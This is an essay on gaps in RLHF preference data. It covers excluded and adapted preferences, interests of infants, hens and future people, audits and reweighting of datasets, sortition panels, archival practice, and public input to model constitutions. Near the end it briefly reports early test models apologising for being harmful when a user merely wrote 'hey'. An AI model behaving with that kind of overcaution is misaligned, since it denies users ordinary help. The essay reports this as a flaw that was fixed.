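A developer who recorded everyone's preferences would record some that should not guide a model. Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people want things that harm them and have preferences about how others behave. Some annotators might enjoy a reply that mocks the minority's mourners. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a milder example, in which most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the model should write the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. On questions of harm, they would consider choosing annotators from those most at risk, or giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. The last rule is risky because the strongest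 objection to a respectful reply might come from someone who hates the minority.

Some exclusion is clearly right, but a developer can exclude a preference without excluding the person who holds it. Someone who would like to see mourners mocked may still be a good judge of whether a recipe is clear. A developer can also easily mistake an unfamiliar view for an uninformed one. For example, a developer might believe that staying indoors for forty days is bad for a grieving person, and discard the judgments of community members who follow that custom. Those members might consider the annotators who recommended going out uninformed, but the developer controls the filter and can impose its view without defending it.

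*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes accounts of informed consent in medical ethics that separate autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology. This test doesn't depend on whether the person applying it approves of the choice, so a doctor who thinks a patient's refusal foolish must still respect it if the patient is capable of deciding. The test would also protect a mourner who freely chooses seclusion. But it gives no reason to reject the preference of a calm, well-informed bigot, which a developer would have to reject because of what it does to others.

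For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and ask whether anyone affected could reasonably reject the rule. A rule against mocking mourners easily passes this test. Harder cases depend on what counts as reasonable, and a company that decides this alone is again extending its own judgment. It could reduce the problem by publishing its grounds for exclusion before it collects data and by letting people outside the company hear objections.

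### Preferences shaped by deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Suppose an annotator whose family has never let her have her own money compares two replies to a woman who wants to open a bank account. She chooses the one that tells the woman to ask her husband first. A developer who records this choice accurately and trains a model on it will pass the restriction on to other women, and women like them will appear to support it. Gabriel warns that a system which follows preferences may act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination. The feminist and critical race scholars cited in *Constructive Alignment* find that unequal power influences preferences about work, care, obedience and speaking up for oneself.

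AI systems can cause adaptation too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that they may shape the preferences they observe, and argues that satisfying a preference they induced is not the same as helping a person flourish. People who have only received secular replies to messages about grief might stop expecting anything else, and later preference data would make them look content.

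The fact that deprived people's preferences adapt to their circumstances doesn't by itself justify leaving them out. Everybody's preferences adapt, including those of a well-paid graduate who has learned to like brisk, confident answers, and nobody proposes to discount hers. Ignoring only poor people's preferences would also deprive them of a say. Outsiders have trouble telling an adapted preference from a considered one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss systems that follow what people would want if they knew more, but this may not correct for adaptation, since a woman may know all about bank accounts and still prefer to ask her husband. They add that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones.

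The argument is more useful as a reason to ask different questions. Lambert and colleagues mention a minority of economists who hold that people have preferences about their own preferences. RLHF does not record these second-order preferences. The annotator might choose the cautious reply but say, if asked, that she hopes her daughter would choose the other. But some people have adapted to the restriction so fully that they would endorse it however the developer phrased the question. To decide what the model should tell other women, the developer would then need a view about what women are entitled to, and could not get it from these data.

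### If what is good does not depend on preferences

A vote can't make a dose of medicine safe, and many philosophers would say it can't make cruelty acceptable. If what is good or right doesn't depend on what people prefer, developers could poll every adult on Earth and fill every gap in their preference data without settling how a model should act.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, so developers should treat preferences as information about what matters, not as the target. They also point out that RLHF annotators typically judge whether a reply meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than stating what they want as users, and the model learns an approximation of that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want developers to aim openly at standards suited to a system's role. In their account, a good assistant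 helps someone with a hard choice without presuming to know what she values or making the choice for her. Such an assistant might ask our mourner about her family's customs before advising her to go out, even if no annotator had heard of the forty days.

The argument refutes the view that a complete poll would be enough, but leaving people out can still do harm. If preferences are information, a developer who leaves people out has less of it. A developer can also find the correct answer without having the right to decide. Coyne draws on work in which a model's outputs must be legitimate as well as correct, and a company that happened to find the best rule for mourners would still have imposed it on them. In matters of taste, such as whether condolences should be two lines long or ten, there may be nothing to discover except what people like.

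Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards for each role, but the minority could be absent from that negotiation too. Where people can't reach an actual agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use rules that those people would hypothetically accept. This takes less effort, but the company has to guess what the minority would accept, and it may know no more about the minority than its annotators did.

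Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good answer for many cases, which is to let groups that disagree each have their own system when it has little effect on anyone but its users. Gârbacea's personalised models would do the same for individuals, within safety limits that apply to everybody. The minority could then have a chatbot that respects its customs, but it would still need a say in the shared limits and in systems that other people use to make decisions about its members.

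### Those who cannot say what they prefer

Infants, animals and people not yet born can't compare two replies, so broader recruitment can't include them. But a chatbot's advice can affect them, as when an exhausted parent asks how to make a baby sleep longer or a smallholder asks for the cheapest way to keep hens. Annotators will probably judge the replies mainly from the point of view of the person asking.

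A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as a common justification for pooling, helps to show the effect. It assumes that everyone's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice. It also assumes that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's score for an outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' scores:

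U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Harsanyi argued separately that the weights, w₁ to wₙ, should be equal. Anyone not among the n individuals in effect has a weight of zero, whatever is at stake for them. Suppose a piece of advice benefits the smallholder by 1 unit and harms each of 20 hens by 0.5 units. If the hens don't count, the advice scores +1. If each hen counts a tenth as much as the smallholder, the gain and the loss cancel out, and at any higher weight the advice does more harm than good.

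The sum treats a hen's suffering and a person's savings as comparable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such comparisons are straightforward even between people. But a developer who ignores the hens is also choosing a weight for them, which is zero. We can't tell from smallholders' preferences whether that weight is right, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say rational choice theory gives no guidance on the value of animal lives.

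These absences differ from the religious minority's. A hen can show which of two floors she prefers, but she has no opinion about which of two replies is better, so nobody has silenced her by failing to ask. The data do leave out her interests, but other people can supply some of what is missing. Designers can write an instruction that extends their own concern to hens, and vets can give evidence about what hurts them, but only a representative could exercise authority on their behalf.

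The main reason to appoint representatives is that they would have a duty to raise these interests every time, whereas an annotator raises them only if she happens to think of them. Parents already speak for infants, who can grow up and object to what their parents did in their name. But an exhausted parent is not a neutral judge of advice about sleep, so a paediatrician may speak better for the baby on that point. Hens can never dismiss a representative who misrepresents them, and people born in 2150 will arrive too late to do so. Their representative might mistake her own opinions for theirs. Appointing several with different views would make this easier to notice.

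Future people's preferences will also depend partly on what people do now, including what they teach through AI systems. A representative who tried to predict those preferences could end up defending whatever preferences today's systems produce. She could more safely defend needs that hardly vary with taste, such as clean water, and future people's freedom to change the rules they inherit.

Developers can also adopt values that they don't derive from anyone's preferences. For example, they can instruct a model to mention risks to a baby even when the parent hasn't asked, without claiming to know what the baby would say. The approach that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour doesn't supply such rules directly, because its moral force comes from fair agreement among rational parties, and an infant can't be one. The parties would almost certainly still agree to protect infants, but they might not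 agree to protect hens. A developer who thought hens should be protected would then have to adopt that rule on its own judgment and take responsibility for it.

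## Rereading and reweighting existing data

A developer who finds a gap in a preference dataset can sometimes narrow it without collecting new data, either by reexamining the existing data or by giving some annotators' judgments more weight. Historians can often only reexamine existing records, because the people they might have asked have died.

### What a court record can show about a person

Prisons, asylums and residential schools kept records to control the people inside them. Carter notes that these records are often the only surviving information about poor or persecuted people, preserved by the institutions that suppressed them. Researchers who read the records against the grain use them to learn about people the record keepers saw only as cases.

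The historian Ranajit Guha, who helped found the Subaltern Studies school of Indian history, did this in his essay *Chandra's Death* (1987). In 1849 Chandra, a young widow in rural Bengal, became pregnant by her brother-in-law, who demanded that her own family deal with the pregnancy. Her mother and sister arranged an abortion, and the medicine killed her. The authorities arrested her relatives and recorded their statements, which survive, but there is no statement from Chandra.

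Guha had to consider why the document existed. The authorities wanted to know who had given Chandra the medicine and whether they had meant to kill her, so the statements mostly answer those questions. One relative admitted giving her the medicine but said she "did not realize that it would kill her". Guha also used details that mattered less to the case. The brother-in-law had threatened to have Chandra made a religious mendicant, living outside her caste, unless the family ended the pregnancy. Women of the family then brought her home and arranged the abortion. Guha added what he knew about the Bagdis, the family's low-ranking caste, and about kinship rules that punished a pregnant widow far more than the man. He read the women's actions as an attempt to save Chandra from becoming an outcast. In *Students As Gravediggers*, Gurumurthy values the essay for documenting how colonial power intersected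 with caste and patriarchy.

Much of this is inference. Relatives accused of murder had a strong motive to call the death an accident and to stress the man's threat. The statements describe an affair, but we can't tell whether Chandra consented to it or wanted the abortion. Guha's view that the women acted out of solidarity fits what they did, but they could also have acted to avoid scandal.

Guha could look for Chandra only because a file mentioned her. Carter raises the harder case of a group that has disappeared from both the archives and people's memories, and quotes St Augustine: "we do not entirely forget what we remember that we have forgotten". Nobody has a reason to search for a group if its existence has been completely forgotten, and Carter says there are no easy answers. He also cites the philosopher Jacques Derrida's warning that naming some victims as examples can further obscure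 others who remain unnamed. Checking a dataset against a list of known groups carries the same risk for groups that are not on the list.

### Traces in preference data

Annotation records can serve purposes that nobody had in mind when collecting them. Developers keep rejected responses so that a model can learn what to avoid, but these responses also show which options annotators had. If annotators rejected most of the many replies that offered prayer, then prayer was unpopular or the replies expressed it badly, whereas if no reply mentioned prayer, annotators had no chance to choose or reject it.

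Abandoned tasks can leave traces too. PRISM had 1,500 participants, but Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) had usable comparisons from only 1,394 when they prepared its ratings for training in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. The other 106 people (7%) are missing from the usable comparisons, but they answered PRISM's opening survey, so a researcher could check whether they differed from the other participants. If they were much older, for example, the chat interface might have put them off. This would still be a guess, because a lost connection and a dislike of the task can leave the same gap in the data.

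Written justifications are closer to the court statements, because people give their reasons in their own words. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, used a language model to classify the reasons participants gave for their preferences in PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Explanations could mention several reasons. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual accuracy and 17.4% fluency. The share mentioning values was 5.7% for the quarter of pairs whose chosen and rejected replies expressed the most similar values, 15.5% and 13.9% for the next two quarters, and 10.4% for the quarter that differed most, so it did not rise steadily as the replies' values diverged.

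These conversations were supposed to bring out values, so the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring values from choices. But 11.4% probably underestimates how often values mattered. A participant who calls a reply helpful may mean that it took her side, just as Chandra's relatives described events in terms that suited the authorities' questions.

People can also reach the same answer from different values. Yao and colleagues describe two participants in their study, one from Singapore and one from China, who both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared mainly about accuracy and the second about social harm and public order, a difference that their agreement alone would not have shown.

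### Audits of the values in a dataset

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of comparisons by hand, so researchers have tried to automate the work. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) first searched nine journals in philosophy and related fields and built a list of seven broad values from them. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 entries from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with one value each. In a trial on 200 entries they agreed closely, scoring 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

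Information seeking (getting facts for immediate use) accounted for 37% of the labelled entries, and wisdom and knowledge (learning for its own sake) for 31%. Well-being and peace had 6%, and justice and rights had 3%. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three complete datasets. When they checked 500 of its answers, 84% were right. These are some of the results:

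| | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

The 0.04% in WebGPT is about eight entries out of 19,578, too few to trust from a classifier that is wrong about one time in six. More importantly, the method could hardly have detected annotators' preferences about these values, so the almost identical chosen and rejected columns don't show that annotators didn't care about them. Each label covers a whole conversation, including the user's request, so a question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking whichever reply the annotator chose. The two conversations in an HH-RLHF pair usually differ only in the last reply, and the classifier read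 at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the part that differed.

The audit's results for the other two datasets are even weaker evidence about choices. For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified the first answer in each pair whether or not annotators had preferred it, and Alpaca GPT-4 contains answers written by GPT-4, not human preferences. Although the audit is weak evidence about what annotators valued, it is useful evidence about the subjects people raised, and it suggests that a developer who wants a model to handle questions of justice should collect more prompts about them.

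The list of values also limits what the audit can find. Obi and colleagues count spiritual health as part of well-being, so a conversation about mourning and prayer would probably get the same label as a request for the fastest way to lose ten pounds, which is one of their examples.

Comparing averages for chosen and rejected responses can hide preferences even when the measurements are good. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that HH-RLHF's chosen responses average 956 characters and its rejected ones 940. Annotators might be indifferent to length, or they might want long answers to some questions and short ones to others. Researchers have to compare the two responses in each pair to tell which is true.

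Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, analyse seven preference datasets. For each pair of responses, they convert both into lists of numbers that capture their meaning and subtract one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then represents the differences with 32 features, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length. The features show which preferences a dataset can measure, and the regression shows which ones annotators expressed.

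The distinction helps developers find values that the data leave out. In PRISM, which drew candidate responses from 21 models, responses to sensitive questions differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. In Community Alignment, which used one model prompted for diverse values, responses differed more in content. A developer can run this part of the audit before paying anyone to choose between responses.

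The second part can reveal a minority's preferences. Community Alignment's annotators strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but because the dataset labels each annotator with a code, Movva and colleagues could estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. They also compared their features with 5,000 explanations written by annotators. In 60% of cases, at least one feature found in the pair of responses matched the explanation, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features not found in the pair.

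A preference found this way still needs interpretation. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Yet three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, and the researchers found that in most of the examples they read, sustainability had nothing to do with the user's request. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that looks for preferences within clusters of similar responses and keeps only those that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data. This could help a developer see whether annotators disliked a subject everywhere or only where it was off topic.

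Developers can also use an audit to remove preferences. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because the request was toxic and the other response complied. Movva and colleagues reversed 1,000 of these votes and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no loss elsewhere. Few people would object to this correction, but a developer could use the same method to reverse votes on religion or politics just as easily.

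Carter's problem returns in these audits. The autoencoder learns from differences between responses, so if no two responses differ over prayer, it will produce no feature for prayer, and the researcher will have no sign that one is missing. Somebody has to bring the idea of prayer from outside the dataset. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) starts from a list of 66 values and has a language model estimate, for each value and each pair, the probability that someone who held that value would choose the first response, choose the second or have no preference. If "no preference" is the most likely answer on nearly every pair, a model can hardly learn that value from the dataset. This method can expose gaps that the other audits miss, but only for values on the list.

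### Counting some people more than others

Once developers know which groups are scarce, they can borrow the standard remedy from survey research and weight each person's answers:

weight = share of the population / share of the sample

Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 20 of 1,000 annotators, or 2%. Each member gets a weight of 0.20/0.02, or 10, and everyone else gets 0.80/0.98, or 0.82. The 20 members now count as 200 people and the other 980 as 800, which matches their shares of the population.

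The cost is precision, since a fifth of the result now depends on 20 people. If one of them clicks on the wrong response, the error counts as much as the same mistake by 12 other annotators. A formula that PracTools' *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size* credits to the statistician Leslie Kish (1965) measures the loss. It gives what the blog Healthcare Economist describes as the approximate size of an equally precise sample in which everyone had the same chance of selection:

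effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here Σw, the sum of the weights, is 1,000. The sum of their squares is 20 × 10² + 980 × 0.816², or about 2,653. Dividing 1,000² by 2,653 gives 377, so the developer has paid 1,000 people but gets the precision of an unweighted sample of 377. On a question that divides people evenly, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to 5.

That may be worth accepting to remove a bias, but weighting removes the bias only if the members who took part resemble those who didn't. Suppose that half the group is online and half is not, and all 20 annotators come from the online half. Response A is the choice of 80% of the online half, 20% of the offline half and 30% of everyone outside the group. In the whole population, 34% prefer A. The unweighted data give 31%, and the weighted data give 40%. Weighting has made the estimate worse because it uses the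 online members' preferences to represent the offline members, most of whom disagree with them.

If a group has no annotators, its share of the sample is zero, so no weight can be calculated for it. A developer could merge it with a similar group, for instance by letting widows who speak English stand in for widows who don't. The totals would then match the census, but the answers attributed to widows who don't speak English would come from widows who do.

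In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether weighting improves a trained model. They used real labels on 3,000 tweets to simulate two equally common types of annotator, one less likely and one more likely than average to call a tweet offensive. A representative dataset had six annotators of each type per tweet. They then deleted three of the more sensitive annotators for each tweet. In a repaired version, they copied the remaining three so that each counted twice.

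The repaired data worked about as well as the representative data for predicting what share of annotators would find a tweet offensive. The unrepaired data did worse, and the gap grew as the two types differed more. But results barely differed between the datasets when the model only had to classify tweets as offensive or not. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the effect of a skewed annotator pool. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying labels did not help on the full set of tweets, though it showed some promise on those that divided annotators most.

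The simulation makes the remedy look more reliable than it would be in practice. Eckman and colleagues deleted annotators at random, so the three who remained did not differ systematically from the three they deleted, but real recruitment seldom leaves people out at random.

### Weighting comparisons that annotators rarely saw

Weights can also correct for scarce comparisons. The method that Chen and colleagues use for wine sales, which gives more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to appear in the data, is an example of inverse probability weighting. They estimate the chance that a customer would consider each wine from its characteristics, and multiply two of these chances to get π, the chance of observing a comparison between the two wines. If each wine has a 10% chance, π is 1% and the comparison counts 100 times. They then look for the preference scores that make this sum, taken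 over all recorded comparisons, as large as possible:

Σ (1/π) × ln P(A preferred to B)

P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the customer's actual preference. The full method also penalises extreme scores. It recommended wines better than a popularity ranking did, especially wines the customer had not bought before.

Suppose a model offers religious comfort in 4% of its replies to mourners, and a developer collecting preference data draws two replies independently for each pair. The chance that exactly one is religious is 2 × 0.04 × 0.96, or 7.7%. In 10,000 pairs, annotators will choose between a religious and a secular reply about 770 times, and each of those choices gets a weight of 13.

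The weights would not change the result of those 770 choices. If annotators took the religious reply in 60% of them, the weighted figure is still 60%. But a reward model cannot fit every comparison perfectly, and without weights, errors on a rare kind of comparison add little to the training loss. Weighting the 770 more heavily pushes the model to fit them more closely, including any careless clicks among them.

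Chen and colleagues' formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero, so it would produce a weight even for a reply the model never writes, but there would be no comparison to apply that weight to.

### Choosing annotators by lottery

Sana and colleagues apply weighting to preference training with a method from citizens' assemblies. Organisers often choose assembly members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. The version they use assigns a probability to every panel that meets the quotas. It makes the chance of the person least likely to be picked as high as possible, then does the same for the next least likely.

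In the earlier example, a panel of 100 that matches the population needs 20 members of the scarce group, so all 20 annotators from that group must serve. Each of the other 980 annotators has about an 8% chance of getting one of the remaining 80 places. A member of the scarce group is therefore about 12 times as likely to serve as anyone else, which is also the ratio between the two survey weights. A panel larger than 100 could not match the population, because it would need more than 20 members of the scarce group.

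The researchers used PRISM's ratings and set quotas so that a panel of raters would match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel they could form had 145 people. They trained models in two ways. The Hard Panel method draws one panel and uses only its members' comparisons. The Soft Panel method keeps everyone's comparisons but weights each person by their chance of being selected, so someone with a 30% chance counts three times as much as someone with a 10% chance. Both methods stop people from gaining influence by rating more responses.

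Sana and colleagues compared these with a model trained on all of PRISM, one trained on PRISM's own representative US sample, and the original model without preference training. They tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to each question five times. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B:

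| Model | People whose ratings it used | Comparisons | Average score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

A model scores 4 when its answer ranks first of five and 0 when it ranks last. The Hard Panel model beat the model trained on all of PRISM in 62% of direct comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52%. The order of the five was the same for two smaller Llama models.

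Sana and colleagues take this as evidence that representative feedback brings models closer to the public's values. The Soft Panel result supports a small effect, since the Soft Panel and the full dataset contain the same comparisons. The Hard Panel's larger lead is harder to explain this way. Sana and colleagues prove that the Soft Panel's training objective is the average of the Hard Panel objectives over every panel the lottery could have drawn. If the Hard Panel led mainly because it matched the population, the Soft Panel should have had much more of the same lead.

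Repetition may explain some of the difference. Every model received the same number of training updates, so training went through the full dataset about twice, the US sample about 12 times and the Hard Panel's comparisons about 20 times. The two models trained on the most repeated data ranked first and second. When the researchers trained these two for fewer steps, so that they changed about as much as the others, the order stayed the same, but training still went through the Hard Panel's comparisons about 12 times. The researchers did not train a model on data from 145 people picked without quotas, which would have shown how much the quotas contributed. They also drew only one panel, and another might have done better or worse.

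The panel was less American than its quotas suggest, with only 56 of its 145 members in the United States and 27 in the UK. The quotas also applied to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could meet its quotas for older people and for Muslims without including any older Muslims. There was no quota for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say".

A lottery has one advantage over ordinary weights when a group is absent from the pool. If a developer sets a quota for widows who speak no English and the pool has none, the software cannot produce a panel that meets the quota. The developer then has to recruit someone who fits or openly drop the quota.

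### Which gaps these methods can close

| What is missing | What must survive in the data | Can rereading or reweighting help? |
|---|---|---|
| Views of annotators who lost the vote | Individual answers and a code for each annotator | Yes |
| Influence of a scarce group | Some members, and a record of who belongs | Yes, with less precision, if they resemble the absent members |
| A value that replies seldom expressed | Some comparisons in which only one reply expressed it | Yes, with less precision |
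| Annotators' reasons | Written explanations | Partly, since people may leave out or misdescribe their reasons |
| A value that no reply expressed | Nothing about it survives | No |
| A group with no annotators | Nothing from it survives | No |

The widow whom nobody recruited belongs in the last row. Her view about prayer belongs in the row above if no reply expressed it. In both cases, a developer can at most learn from an audit what to collect, and only if somebody has thought to look for what is missing. Weighting can make such gaps harder to notice. A developer can truthfully report that a weighted dataset matches the census by age, sex and ethnicity, and a reader may conclude from this that nobody is missing.

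## Collecting from people who were left out, and accepting refusal

When a group has no annotators, a developer can find out what its members think only by asking them. Archivists had the same problem with people missing from their collections, and in the twentieth century they began seeking those people out.

### How archives went looking

Archives used to concentrate on governments and social elites. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, write that archives began recording other people's lives in earnest only with the rise of social history in the 1960s. One method was oral history, in which an interviewer records a person's memories for an archive, usually with a transcript. Interviewers can reach people who never wrote anything down, including people who can't read. But memories change over the years, and an interview is often better evidence of what an event means to the speaker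 now than of exactly what happened.

The American archivist Helen Samuels promoted a more systematic approach, called documentation strategy, in the 1980s. Archivists usually choose among existing papers. Samuels wanted them to start with a subject or a place, work out what records it needed, and look for whatever was missing. As Carter summarises her argument, archivists may have to step in while other people are creating records, and sometimes create records themselves. For example, an archivist documenting a town's factory might find plenty of board minutes and union newsletters but nothing from the night cleaners, and so interview them. A developer who worked this way would list the people affected by a chatbot's replies about grief before asking which of them a vendor could supply.

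Archivists disagree about what collecting from people who were left out achieves. Luciana Duranti suggested that seeking out what is missing protects an archive's impartiality. Carter answers that no archive is impartial, and that new voices add viewpoints but don't make the collection objective. He seems to be right, since someone still has to choose whom to interview, for example the cleaners and not the drivers.

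Community archives give that decision to the people whose records they hold. The founders of the Canadian Gay Archives wrote in 1982 that a "conspiracy of silence" had robbed gay men and lesbians of their history, and they set out to recover it themselves. Carter thinks such archives can accept public grants and professional advice without losing their independence. Many depend on volunteers and short-term funding, and some avoid large institutions because they fear their collections will be absorbed.

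A People's Archive of Police Violence in Cleveland began in 2015, after a Cleveland police officer shot and killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old boy who had been playing with a toy gun. Residents use its website to submit stories, photographs and spoken testimony about experiences that police, government and news accounts leave out. A police file may also contain residents' words, but only as answers to an investigator's questions, like the statements of Chandra's relatives, while contributors to the archive can describe things no investigator asked about, such as a traffic stop.

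Because contributors choose to take part, their stories can't show how common such experiences are. The same limitation would apply if a developer invited bereaved people to send in replies that had comforted them. She might discover kinds of reply that no model had offered, but she couldn't tell from the submissions how many people would want each kind.

### Collecting for a purpose

Jo and Gebru want machine-learning researchers to adopt some of these habits. They contrast "laissez-faire" collection, which takes whatever is available, with "interventionist" collection, which starts from a decision about what the data should cover. An archive publishes that decision as a mission statement. The Schlesinger Library in Massachusetts, for instance, commits to documenting women's lives. A more detailed collection policy then sets out what to look for and where.

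Archivists also keep records of their own decisions. At the Hoover Archives in California, committees set the mission and the collection policy, and then professional staff judge whether each collection fits. Other staff go through the folders and may discard some for privacy or irrelevance. A later reader can use a record of each step to find out why something is missing. A mission statement also helps expose gaps, because anyone can compare it with what the archive holds.

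*Lessons from Archives* takes as its example WebText, the dataset OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-2. OpenAI collected about 8 million documents by following links from Reddit that had at least three net upvotes. According to a 2013 survey, Reddit's American users were more likely to be young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement for WebText that presents it as research material, unsuitable for commercial products. They drafted another for a companion dataset of English as spoken by Americans who seldom write online. For this dataset, they suggest using existing community archives, sending recording kits to rural areas, and collecting oral histories in immigrant neighbourhoods. They didn't build it, so nobody knows how much it would have changed the model.

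A mission statement for judgments about grief might promise to include recently bereaved adults who don't read English or use the internet. The collection policy could then name hospices, congregations and widows' associations to approach. Recruiting through organisations has a statistical cost, because members of the same congregation tend to think alike. If a developer recruits n people, with m from each organisation, the usual approximation is

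effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how much more alike two members of an organisation are than two people chosen at random. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they always agree. If ρ is 0.1, a sample of 100 widows made up of 20 from each of five congregations gives about as much information as 34 widows chosen independently, while a sample of two from each of 50 organisations gives about as much as 91. The developer would do better to approach many organisations than to rely on a few helpful ones, although each new organisation takes time to find and persuade.

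Small developers may not be able to afford these interviews alone. Jo and Gebru point to library consortia, whose members share purchases and collections. There were more than 170 consortia by 2003. Developers could similarly split the cost of one set of interviews. But consortia have also led to needless committees, delays and inequality between richer and poorer members. Companies may also not want to share data that give them an advantage.

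Jo and Gebru acknowledge that deliberate selection gives power to whoever selects, but they argue that several layers of reviewers spread this power more widely than a single engineer compiling a dataset would. That holds only if the reviewers differ from one another, because five graduates who have never planned a funeral could all approve a dataset with the same gap.

### Asking the public for rules

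Developers have also asked outsiders to help with the written principles that now serve some of the same purposes as preference data. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an early exercise that the company ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about its Model Spec. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a series of meetings.

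| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 1,000 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the US | Scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups |
| How the organisers chose them | A sample meant to represent the country by age, gender, income and geography, screened for familiarity with AI | A varied pool of people who could read English | The company sought out traditions with a long history of thinking about character |
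| What they did | Proposed rules and voted on them | Ranked four replies to each prompt and gave reasons | Held discussions with the company |
| What they could influence | The constitution of a test model | The Model Spec, if OpenAI's reviewers agreed | Possibly Claude's constitution, training and tests |
| What changed | The test model showed less stereotype bias | OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec | Anthropic tried out a tool that reminds Claude of its commitments |

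The 2023 sample was less representative than it looks in the table. To take part, people had to say that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. Anthropic added this screen because participants in its pilots were confused and wrote off-topic statements. This was understandable, but it excluded people who are affected by AI but don't follow the subject. An interviewer could have included some of them by explaining the task, though this would have cost more.

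Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people who vote alike. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements it judged hateful, irrelevant, duplicate or unworkable, which left 275. The organisers then merged similar statements and kept those that passed a threshold of agreement in both opinion groups that Polis found. If one group had 80% of the participants and 95% of its members supported a rule, but only 30% of the other group did, overall support would be 82%. The rule could still fail because too few people in the smaller group supported it.

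This protects a minority from rules it dislikes, if the minority is large enough for the software to find. It does much less for a rule that only a minority wants. A rule about offering prayer to mourners who mention their faith would need support from people with no interest in prayer. Some rules did get such support, including one about being accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic drew on this public exercise when it added a disability principle for Claude 3.

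To measure the effect, Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. About half of the concepts and values in the two documents overlapped. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less stereotype bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and the difference was especially large for disability and physical appearance. Both models gave answers closer to those of American liberals than to those of American conservatives.

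The public's principles may have had less effect than they could have, because Anthropic used the same training prompts for both constitutions and some of the principles may not have been relevant to any of them. For example, a rule about mourners would change little if no prompt mentioned a death. Anthropic later called using the same prompts a likely mistake. Early versions of both models also apologised for being harmful when a user just wrote "hey", which Anthropic fixed by reducing the weight on harmlessness data. The public did not vote on that weight, though it affected every reply. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), the research paper on the exercise, says researchers had no well-defined process for bringing collective input into training, and presents the exercise as a method for filling that gap.

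In 2025, OpenAI asked participants for judgments instead of rules. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, each with four replies: three intended to cover different realistic opinions and one from OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Much as in Community Alignment, this gave participants more to choose from than two similar answers. They ranked the replies and explained their rankings, in their native language if they liked, and could write their own criteria. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

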